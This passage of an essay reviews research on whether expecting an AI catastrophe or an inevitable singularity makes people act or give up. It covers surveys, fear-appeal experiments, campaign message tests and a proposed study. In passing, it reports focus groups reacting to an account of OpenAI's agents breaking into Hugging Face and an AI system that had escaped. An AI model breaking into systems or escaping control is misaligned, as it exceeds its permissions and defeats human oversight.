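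Low expectations may also reduce the quality of people's work more than they discourage people from doing it. In studies of schoolchildren, Jacquelynne Eccles and her colleagues found that those who expected to do well in mathematics got better marks, while the choice to take more mathematics depended more on how much they valued the subject. If adults are similar, people who think AI safety matters enormously might stay in the field despite poor odds but do worse work.

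A related worry is that a forecast of failure may fulfil itself, because if talented people read that the problem is hopeless and work on something else, success becomes less likely. Yudkowsky answers that people should decide what is true without regard to the consequences of believing it. Yet in his 2025 essay he accepts that some expectations cause what they predict, since he thinks a person who expects to break down is more likely to do so. He would say that this applies to plans about one's own behaviour, whereas the fate of the world is a matter of fact. This distinction is harder to make for a whole community, because a forecast that humanity will fail is partly a forecast of how hard its members will try.

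The 2022 post made such a forecast when it said that, in the end, nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger. By January 2024 MIRI had decided that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and others more willing to discuss extinction. The book followed in 2025. Yudkowsky may still be right about the end. But he had kept working, as his own advice recommended, which left him better placed to take an opportunity that anyone who had stopped because of his forecast would have missed.

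### The evidence that the advice works

All this advice rests on introspection and on what people say helped them. Readers' accounts of the 2022 post are mixed. One reader said it had finally convinced him to work on making AI safe, because he could no longer assume that the experts would manage. Raymond Arnold, who asked Yudkowsky to write the 2025 essay, said he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about AI and that it helped to be told he could choose not to. Gretta, a former therapist who works at MIRI, writes in *For Every Ailment* that she finds it hard to look straight at the possible end of humanity "without crumpling" and hasn't completely solved the problem even for herself.

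People who still work on AI risk and write about how they cope have found something that works for them, while those who left the field in despair have less reason to comment. Because people differ so much, Bensinger suggested trying several attitudes and keeping whichever helps. This is sensible, but it makes the advice hard to refute.

No published survey appears to have tested whether AI safety workers who judge themselves by their contribution are happier, less likely to burn out or more productive than those who judge themselves by the odds. MIRI's internal survey covered its researchers' estimates of the risk but not their wellbeing. A useful survey would have to follow the same people for several years, including those who quit, and measure their work by something besides their own opinion of it.

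Salamon's own experience shows why it would have to last that long. In about 2016 she wanted a child, but decided to wait because she thought AI might arrive soon and that she could help make it safe. Salamon says she examined her feelings with every technique she knew, and the people she consulted mostly thought the decision sound. She asked them again a few years later, and the decision still seemed to have worked. But she had sunk into what she calls a "bleached out depression", in which she found it hard to care about anything and could easily go through the motions of trying. She had trouble seeing this, so a questionnaire in those years might well have recorded her as coping.

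## The view that believing the singularity is inevitable gives agency away

The advice to act well whatever the odds is for people who already expect a singularity. Some critics think the expectation itself weakens people's sense of agency, whether they are hopeful or frightened. They argue that people who think a singularity is inevitable come to believe that technology determines the future and that they can only watch.

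The critics object to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. In the earlier treaty example, a strict determinist would think the treaty made no difference to the chance of disaster, whether he thought that chance was high or low. But many people who call the singularity inevitable mean only that someone will build the machines, which is roughly what Vinge meant.

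### Technology as the actor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against determinism in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is an agent that determines its own future. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean predictable. Nobody could have predicted the social effects of cars or social media from the technology alone, because those effects also depended on what people did with it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the future is unpredictable partly because people haven't yet decided what to do, whereas Vinge thought it would become unpredictable because machines would take over.

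Writers who are hopeful about AI can be as deterministic as those who fear it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that enthusiasts describe AGI as "an alkahest that will dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". An alkahest was the alchemists' universal solvent. People who expect AI to dissolve parliaments soon have little reason to ask one to pass a law.

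Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap when they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans that might act on its own, and few considered politics, the power of the large technology companies or what society might do. The review left out books and blogs, where much of the argument about treaties and bans takes place. A paper's neglect of politics is also weak evidence of whether its readers feel powerless.

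Bareis and colleagues criticize this literature but give several examples of its influence. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to give such warnings, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI. People who saw themselves as spectators would be unlikely to have this kind of influence.

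### Hope and despair in two communities

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied a hopeful community and a despairing one. The hopeful one was a philosophical society whose two-day conference at a British university in 2016 drew about 60 people. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The despairing one was LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, where Singler mostly read discussions without joining in.

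During the conference, the program AlphaGo was playing a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. One speaker was pleased when it won because he had bet on roughly when a machine would beat a top player. A Twitter user who had watched a whole game wrote "NOW I'm scared". Their feelings were opposite, but neither had any part in the contest, and the critics think believers relate to AI in general in the same way.

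But Singler also found calls to action in both communities. One of the conference speakers wanted to use technology to end suffering, and told an audience of young academics that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". On LessWrong, the most extreme case was a 2010 post in which a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage".

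In Roko's argument, a machine that doesn't exist has great power over living people. But its threat makes sense only if people's efforts affect whether or when it arrives, since otherwise it would have no reason to demand their help. Singler compares frightening stories like this one to religious prophecy, which often describes a coming disaster in order to change how people behave. She also thinks people can find it reassuring to know where the future is heading, even when it makes them despair.

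Her work describes how believers talk at one conference and on one forum. She did not track what they did afterwards, so her work can't show whether talking this way made anyone more passive.

### Faith in progress as a substitute for control

Psychologists have some experimental evidence for the hopeful view. According to compensatory control theory, people dislike seeing the world as random, so when they can't control events themselves, they take comfort in believing that something else does. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* lists studies in which people who felt a loss of control believed more in God, conspiracies or superstitions.

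Rutjens's doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012), describes four experiments on whether faith in human progress can serve the same purpose. He ran them in the Netherlands with Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt, and they first published them in 2010. In the first, students recalled a recent bad event that they either could or could not control. They then read a short essay arguing that progress is an illusion, and rated its author on traits such as intelligence. The later experiments used different ways of lowering people's sense of control and different measures of belief.

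| How people came to feel less control | People | Measure | Less control | More control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an event they could not control | 36 | Rating of the anti-progress author (1 to 9) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Giving reasons why the future is uncontrollable | 155, about half of whom read this essay | Rating of the anti-progress author (1 to 9) | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Being on a flight, compared with being on campus | 43 | Belief in progress (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.4 |
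| Both of the first two tasks | 43 | Rise in a line drawn to show moral progress by 2100 | 6.8 mm | 1.1 mm |

The other students in the second experiment read an equally critical essay about the Dutch railways. Feeling less control made almost no difference to their ratings of its author (4.6 against 4.7), so it had not simply made people more negative about everything they read. In an earlier part of the fourth experiment, students who felt less control also gave higher priority to funding stem cell research and nanotechnology, which is a kind of delegation to scientists.

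Most of the participants were women of about 20, and the groups were small. The flight is the most natural setting but the weakest experiment, because nobody assigned the 25 passengers to fly. Some may have been more cheerful about the future because they were going on holiday.

A larger test did not support the theory. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Aaron Kay and Michiel van Elk (2018) repeated an influential experiment by Kay and others, in which people who recalled a lack of control believed more strongly in a controlling God. With 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, they did not find the effect. They tested belief in God rather than in progress, but their method was close to that of Rutjens's first experiment, which had 36 usable participants.

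Even if Rutjens's results hold up, they show that lacking control leads people to believe in progress, not that the belief makes them passive. A critic who talked a powerless person out of his hopes for superintelligence might take away a comfort without giving him any more control. The theory also fits recent opinion on AI poorly. Most Americans told Pew that they had little or no control over AI in their own lives, yet far more are worried about AI than excited by it. Perhaps people find no comfort in progress that they feel unable to control.

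### Whether faith in progress leads people to do less

A second set of experiments tested whether belief in scientific progress changes behaviour. In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), Marijn Meijers and Rutjens report four experiments in which people read a news article saying either that science was advancing rapidly or that its progress was doubtful. According to AXA Foundation's *Is science always the environment's best friends?*, one version praised medical advances and new technologies for fighting climate change, while the other stressed that scientists still couldn't solve problems such as cancer.

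Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior* describes one of the experiments, with 43 university students. After reading an article, they answered questions about how random the world seemed and whether they planned to do things like wash clothes at a lower temperature. They then chose products in a virtual shop, where one of the three options in each of six categories was organic. Students who had read the hopeful article saw the world as more orderly, had weaker environmental intentions, and were less likely to choose the organic products.

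Meijers and Rutjens think this sense of order explains the result, because people who feel that things are under control can relax. A simpler explanation is that the students believed what they read. If science will soon solve climate change, washing at a lower temperature matters less, just as saving for retirement matters less to someone who expects AI to make everything free. The 43 students all read either a hopeful or a doubtful article, so we can't tell whether hope reduced their efforts or doubt increased them.

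These results support only half of the critics' view. They suggest that a person who expects superintelligence to cure every disease may do less about disease now. But people who read that progress was doubtful saw the world as less orderly and did more. If the same is true of AI, a frightening forecast should make people more active, because it makes the future seem out of control. The experiments don't show that dread and hope have the same effect, though a virtual shopping trip is weak evidence of how people respond to possible extinction.

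### How people treat what seems certain

Believing that an outcome is inevitable may also change how much people want it. Before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave voters different information about how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he was from the other party. The researchers, who published the study in 2002, called this anticipatory rationalisation. People who supported neither party, and presumably cared less about the result, did not show the effect.

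In other cases people resist, such as when a change is likely but not certain. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the government had definitely decided to introduce them, and others read that the change was likely but could still fail. Compared with people who read nothing about the law's prospects, the first group liked the lower limits more and the second group liked them less.

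This suggests that "superintelligence is certain" and "superintelligence is very likely" could have opposite effects. The first might lead the pharmacist to look for advantages in a future she can't prevent, while the second might make her more determined to prevent it. But a government has the power to impose a speed limit, whereas an executive who declares superintelligence inevitable is only making a forecast, which readers can doubt. Laurin (2018) also found that people rationalised a change much more once it had happened. She surveyed people shortly before and after events such as San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, and they viewed the ban more favourably once it took effect, although they had known it was coming. On this evidence, most people would not accept a singularity until it arrived.

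The Future of Life Institute's survey is consistent with this view. Most respondents expected superhuman AI and still wanted strict regulation, but they may have thought it was likely rather than certain. The survey can't show how they would have answered if they had thought it was certain.

Recent research on support for AI regulation has mostly measured beliefs other than inevitability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a survey that asked whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences were and whether it needed regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to examine how perceived risk and trust in institutions relate to support for slowing AI down. Neither set of questions covers inevitability. A useful survey would ask people how likely it is that someone will build superintelligence,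 then how likely that would be if governments tried to stop it, and would count those who gave the same answer to both as determinists.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Critics also argue that calling the singularity inevitable can help cause it, whereas predicting an asteroid strike does not make one more likely. Suppose three companies could build superintelligence, and each would rather stop than take the risk if it were 90% sure the other two would stop too. If each is certain the others will carry on, all three will carry on, and their forecasts will prove correct. With the same technology, all three would stop if each came to trust the others to do so.

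Something like this happens in real arguments about AI. Vinge's argument from competition assumes that rivals will carry on, whereas the employees who signed the July letter evidently did not think the race was inevitable. But a race that depends on beliefs may still be very hard to stop, because each company would need good evidence about its rivals, including those in other countries, and hope among its own staff would not provide that evidence.

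A forecast can be true even if it is bad for the people who hear it. A patient may lose heart on learning that her tumour is inoperable, but her reaction has no bearing on whether a surgeon could remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue that the forecasts are wrong. They expect AI to affect society gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from every earlier one. A reader who accepts this objection may still think that people can steer the change. Many of the people who campaign for a treaty, for example, believe that AI is unlike other technologies but reject determinism.

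### A good outcome that depends on nobody

Some people fear they would lose their agency even if everything went well. Katja Grace, who is known for surveying AI researchers, described this fear in "The other side of the tidal wave" (2023). She put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10–20%, but was more distressed than that risk alone would explain. Even if everyone survived, she expected superhuman AI to end or disrupt much of what she valued, such as taking pride in skills, working out how to achieve things, and friendships in which people are of some use to each other.

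One reader said that a future in which machines gradually took over every human skill seemed in many ways worse than sudden death, and wanted to live in a history shaped by "actual people". Others replied that people still love chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Chess suggests that people can still enjoy a skill after machines surpass them, but Grace was also worried about usefulness. The pharmacist could go on checking prescriptions for pleasure after a machine had learned to do it perfectly, but no patient would depend on her, and being depended on may be the part of the work she cares about.

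This fear is about how much agency people will have later, so it needn't weaken their sense of agency today, but it can change what they think is worth doing. Suppose the pharmacist values extinction at 0, life much as it is now at 100, and survival in a world run by machines at 20. She thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence would leave everyone alive, so a future with superintelligence is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 to her. Raising the chance of survival by ten percentage points would add only 2. Raising the chance of a lasting ban by ten points would add a tenth of the difference between 100 and 16, or 8.4.

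Her brother gives the same probabilities but thinks life among machines would be as good as life now. For him, a ten-point increase in the chance of safe AI is worth 10, and a ten-point increase in the chance of a ban is worth only 2. If both act on these figures, he will support AI safety research and she will campaign for a ban. If she thought a ban was impossible, she would have much less to work for than he has, even though they agree about the danger. One of Grace's readers had gone into genetics instead of AI because no future with AGI seemed both good and realistic. Another had begun to think life might stay mostly the same because political movements to block superintelligence were gaining support.

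### Campaigners and readers of headlines

PauseAI, the hunger strikers and the Future of Life Institute are hard for the critics to explain, because they take superintelligence very seriously and spend much of their time trying to change what happens. A critic can reply that they don't think it is inevitable, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open whether anyone will. But if everyone who acts counts as a disbeliever, the critics' view can never be shown to be wrong. To test it, researchers would have to measure belief in inevitability first and behaviour afterwards.

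A related charge is that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. An ordinary person has some chance of influencing these problems, so being distracted from them would be one way of giving up agency. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

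Each participant in the three main groups saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, depending on the group. A control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

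The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
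| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, they corrected their results for the number of tests. After the correction, only the first increase of 0.18 was clearly distinguishable from chance. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, the only result that supports the claim of distraction, came very close. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

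A few alarming headlines did not reliably make people care less about present problems. This is some evidence against the critics, but someone can worry about faked videos and catastrophe equally and still feel unable to do anything about either. The researchers also asked about signing a petition and about the perceived power of AI, which would have been more direct evidence about agency, but their article reports only the ratings of risks and benefits.

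The charge may apply more strongly to institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that it is largely unsupported there too, since attention to current harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as open, because public concern doesn't determine how governments allocate money, expertise and regulators' time. If a regulator assigns five of its twenty inspectors to catastrophic risks, it has five fewer to check hiring software, however worried the public is about both.

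## Does expecting catastrophe make people more or less willing to act on AI?

LeCun thinks people who come to expect an AI catastrophe will probably give up, while Soares thinks they will be more likely to act. Researchers have surveyed people who expect the world to end, given people frightening articles about AI, and tested campaign messages. So far they have found little support for LeCun's view, but almost all their results concern what people think or intend rather than what they do.

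### People who expect the world to end

The largest of these surveys is about the end of the world in general. For *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologists Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In mid-2025, after registering their hypothesis and analysis plan, they surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline or evangelical Protestant, Jewish or Muslim, or had no religion. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of them agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

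Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others a comet or solar flare destroying the planet. The questionnaire therefore measured five beliefs separately.

The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how well they could tolerate its effects, and how far they would support extreme action against it (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). The extreme actions were devoting 10% of America's GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and the social order.

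| Belief | People who scored higher tended to |
|---|---|
| The end is near | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | support extreme action less |
| I have some personal control over it | support extreme action more |
| It will turn out to be a good thing | tolerate the risk more and support extreme action more |

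The first row is evidence that expecting the end doesn't make people indifferent to what happens before it. Billet says in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that such people care deeply, whereas earlier researchers had suggested that they have short time horizons and care less about the future. He also says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That is closer to LeCun's view, but Billet's survey did not test the claim.

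Of the beliefs in the table, personal control is the closest to a sense of agency. People who felt they had some influence over the end of the world were more willing to accept dramatic government and economic measures. This fits the view that frightened people act when they see something that would help. But participants rated their control over the end of the world, not over the risk they had just read about. Someone who believes prayer could delay the end might score highly without thinking she could do anything about AI.

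A sense of control may also make people calmer. Billet told DW that people who think they have a role to play in the apocalypse, and who expect a utopia after it, can tolerate threats that distress others. Some people who expect a singularity and calmly carry on with their work may be calm for the same reasons. If so, their calm depends partly on hope, and Yudkowsky's advice is for people who have lost hope.

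Of the beliefs in the table, the belief that God will end the world is the closest to fatalism, and people who held it were less willing to support extreme action. An enthusiast who thinks superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does might react the same way. However, a religious believer may oppose martial law because she thinks interfering with God's plan is wrong, while few people object morally to interfering with a technology.

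Billet and his colleagues could not explain why people who welcomed the end were also keener on extreme action to prevent disasters. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for it. People who expect a better world to follow the collapse of this one may like the idea of overthrowing the government. Or some people may tend to agree with strongly worded statements, whatever the subject, which would create a link between welcoming the end and supporting martial law. It would also exaggerate the link between expecting the end soon and wanting drastic measures, which is the result that counts most against LeCun.

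The data are correlational, so they can't show that expecting the end changes how people respond to risks. The researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism, but some other trait may lead people both to expect the end and to want drastic measures. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that the beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16% in how well they tolerated them. People with the same beliefs therefore still differed a great deal in both respects.

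Supporting extreme action is also different from acting. A person can support martial law because she feels powerless and wants someone stronger to take over, as compensatory control theory would predict. Participants could not take any of the three extreme actions alone, and the researchers did not ask about smaller steps such as writing a letter.

The results for AI are the least clear. About 280 people answered questions about each kind of risk, and the technological category combined AI with disinformation. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* and the news reports describe the results for all five categories together, so the pattern could be weaker or stronger for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war.

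### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested the effect of alarm about AI more directly in an experiment for her Oxford master's dissertation, apparently in 2023. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article described only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

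The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

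People who read the fearful article were more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information about the risks, and start a conversation about them, in the next six months. The hopeful article had a similar effect. Both effects were small, and people who felt stronger fear or hope said they were more likely to do these things. If LeCun were right about most people, the fearful article should have made its readers less willing to engage with the subject.

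Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for this. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers who felt more fear also tended to support regulation more. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but made up for it partly because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, and partly because they found the article more credible. Their confidence is a form of response efficacy, so this result agrees with the health research on fear appeals.

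The mixed article fits that research less well. It combined a serious threat with signs that people could reduce it, so it should have done best. But Roniger reports a significant increase in intentions to read and talk about AI only for the purely fearful and purely hopeful articles. The mixed article may have failed because it described other people's efforts. Learning that scientists are making progress gives a reader more reason to trust a regulator, but it doesn't tell her what she could do herself.

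The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, while people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support one. Whether hope makes people more willing to act therefore depends on the action. Someone who thinks current efforts are going well may want a regulator to continue them but see no need for a pause. A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence, as Soares does, has some reason to prefer the fearful article.

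Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution. This was her first experiment of the kind, and she had only a summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without strong hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods. When someone asked whether the articles might differ in more than emotion, she agreed that they certainly did. She had written them herself to keep them comparable, and measured readers' emotions to help separate the effect of fear from other differences. Measuring emotions can't fully solve the problem, because she controlled which article people read but not how afraid they felt. People who were already worried about AI may have felt more fear while reading and also been more likely to support a pause.

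She also found that Republicans saw more risk from AI than other people did but were less willing to support regulating it. Greater alarm does not lead people to support a policy they dislike for other reasons.

### Messages that people say would move them

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care more about AI risks, takes a different view from both LeCun and Soares. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by two Seismic staff members and two co-authors from other organisations, accepts that AI could cause human extinction. It argues that campaigners should mostly talk about something else, because warnings of extinction have been widely publicised since 2023 without producing a mass movement.

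Trippenbach and colleagues base their main psychological argument on terror management theory, which proposes that reminders of death make people anxious. To protect themselves, people cling more firmly to what they already believe and dismiss or avoid the message that made them anxious. The researchers expect "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to have this effect. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

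A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least persuasive. A message got a positive score if people picked it as the most persuasive more often than as the least, and a negative score if they did the opposite.

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the weakest theme in every group.

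These scores are a doubtful measure of the "potential to mobilize" that Trippenbach and colleagues claim for jobs and children. The researchers describe respondents as choosing which message would make people more likely to act, and also as choosing which was more compelling. Either way, respondents only judged messages and didn't have to act. The method also only ranks the messages. If everyone found a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction, the extinction message would lose every comparison between the two, even if it would bring in nearly as many signatures. The ranking could also look the same if none of the messages would get anyone to act.

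Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt the ranking. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme could therefore lead people to take a programming course instead of writing to Congress as the campaigners want.

The results also fit the argument about death poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. When the focus groups discussed children, participants also kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. It seems more likely that people respond to dangers they can picture happening to someone they know. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that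 terror management theory applies to AI. They also concede that warnings of mortal danger prompted action by people in the AI safety community, including themselves, but suggest that such people are unusual.

They hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might persuade legislators to require safety tests before companies release a model. The pharmacist who wants compulsory tests could then get them with the support of voters who have never thought about extinction. Those who hope for this admit that legislators might pass something narrower, such as an age limit.

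Nine months after the Seismic test, people had a real event to picture. The research company Engagious ran focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants used dials to show their reactions to a script about AI risks as they listened. The July script supported its claims about catastrophe by citing warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

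For the August groups, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that the July groups had regarded as conjecture seemed plausible to the August groups. Engagious had expected that starting with familiar worries, such as jobs and harm to children, would be enough, but found that it also needed a real example.

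The comparison between the rounds is loose because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants then mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had impressed few people, with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the work. Still, a story about an AI system that had already escaped seems to have had more effect on conservatives than the opinions of three famous executives.

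The July groups supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they were worried about a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis. People evidently don't need to expect extinction to want safety tests, though none of the six policies would stop companies from building superintelligence.

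Some participants supported the policies but doubted that they would work. Several liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, although most of them favoured a binding international agreement. A more frightening account of Hugging Face would not resolve either group's doubts about response efficacy.

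### Why support for a cause may not lead to action

All this research assumes that people who become more worried about AI, or more supportive of a policy, are more likely to act. An experiment on petitions gives some reason to doubt this. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14,779 British adults had short text conversations with AI models. The researchers told the models to persuade people to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and protecting trees. One petition opposed facial recognition, but none concerned a catastrophe caused by AI. A control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

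To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026.

The researchers had tried 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 8 in the second, so they could check whether the versions that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures. They found almost no relationship, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. With so few versions to compare, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5 and 0.8.

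In the second experiment, the models that gave people facts and evidence about the issue changed opinions most but added the fewest signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when, where and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. Giving people evidence that individual actions produce results was not among the three best strategies, which counts slightly against the view that response efficacy is what matters. Facts still got many people to sign, so the experiment does not show that informing people is useless.

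Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among people who did. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 already support safety tests for AI. A frightening article wins over 20 of the other 60, none of whom does anything. A letter giving the state committee's address changes nobody's mind but gets 10 of the original supporters to write to the committee. Support in an opinion poll would rise from 40 to 60 because of the article, but the committee would hear only from the 10 people prompted by the letter.

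The pharmacist is one of the 40. She already wants the tests, so a more alarming forecast may not motivate her much more, while a form and a deadline might get her to write. Many of the people Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard were probably in the same position, since nearly all already wanted to make the risk a global priority. If the organisers had handed out a letter to sign at the door, the number of signatures would have been better evidence of how the talk affected behaviour.

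The petition experiment also has limits. The researchers paid people to take part, which guaranteed their attention, and measured signing at the end of the same session. Signing a petition takes little effort. A model also asked each person to sign and let them do so immediately, whereas people who read a forecast about AI usually have to find something to do for themselves.

### An experiment that could settle the question

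A better experiment would measure what people do about AI and go on measuring it for months. Researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to read a frightening forecast about AI and the other half to read an equally long article about some ordinary use of it. Everyone would then learn how to write to their representative about AI safety. Within each half, the researchers would give a random half of the participants evidence that such letters have influenced legislation, and help with a first draft. This makes four groups, and the main views predict different results:

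| View | Effect of the forecast without help | Effect of the forecast with help |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm leaves people powerless (LeCun) | Fewer people write | Fewer people write |
| Alarm moves people to act (Yudkowsky and Soares) | More people write | More people write |
| Alarm works only when people see something they can do | No more people write, and perhaps fewer | More people write |

The researchers should ask people before and after the reading how likely disaster would be with and without a strict AI treaty, to see whether the forecast persuades them that nothing would help. A fifth group could read that superintelligence is inevitable, to test the critics' claim that this belief makes people passive.

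The main outcome would be the number of letters that representatives' offices confirmed receiving, measured immediately and again after three and six months. The researchers could also pay participants a small amount and let them donate some of it to an AI safety group. To look for withdrawal, they could ask about sleep, saving for retirement and time spent with friends. Invitations to the later surveys should not mention AI. Otherwise, people who had started to avoid the subject would be the least likely to reply, and the researchers would miss the effect that LeCun predicts.

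The experiment would need to be large because few people write to their representatives. If 5% of people would write anyway and the forecast raised this to 7%, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting whether the forecast's effect was two points larger with help than without it, they would need about 4,400 in each of the four groups. That is nearly 18,000 people, and more if some dropped out. A sample this large is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses across their two experiments, but following people for six months would cost more.

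Even this experiment would test only one article, which takes minutes to read. Researchers could test hours of exposure by offering a random half of the participants a free copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and following both halves for a year. Many recipients would never open the book, so the study would need still more participants. It would also have to exclude anyone the book might seriously harm.

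## What research on nuclear war and climate change shows about fear, efficacy and action

Nobody has yet run such an experiment on AI, but psychologists have studied much the same questions about nuclear war and climate change. Both threaten everyone, and one person can do very little about either. If efficacy determines whether fear leads to action or paralysis, people who acted on these threats should have been more confident that they could make a difference than people who didn't. Surveys mostly support this. Frightening messages without advice on what to do should also leave people passive, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

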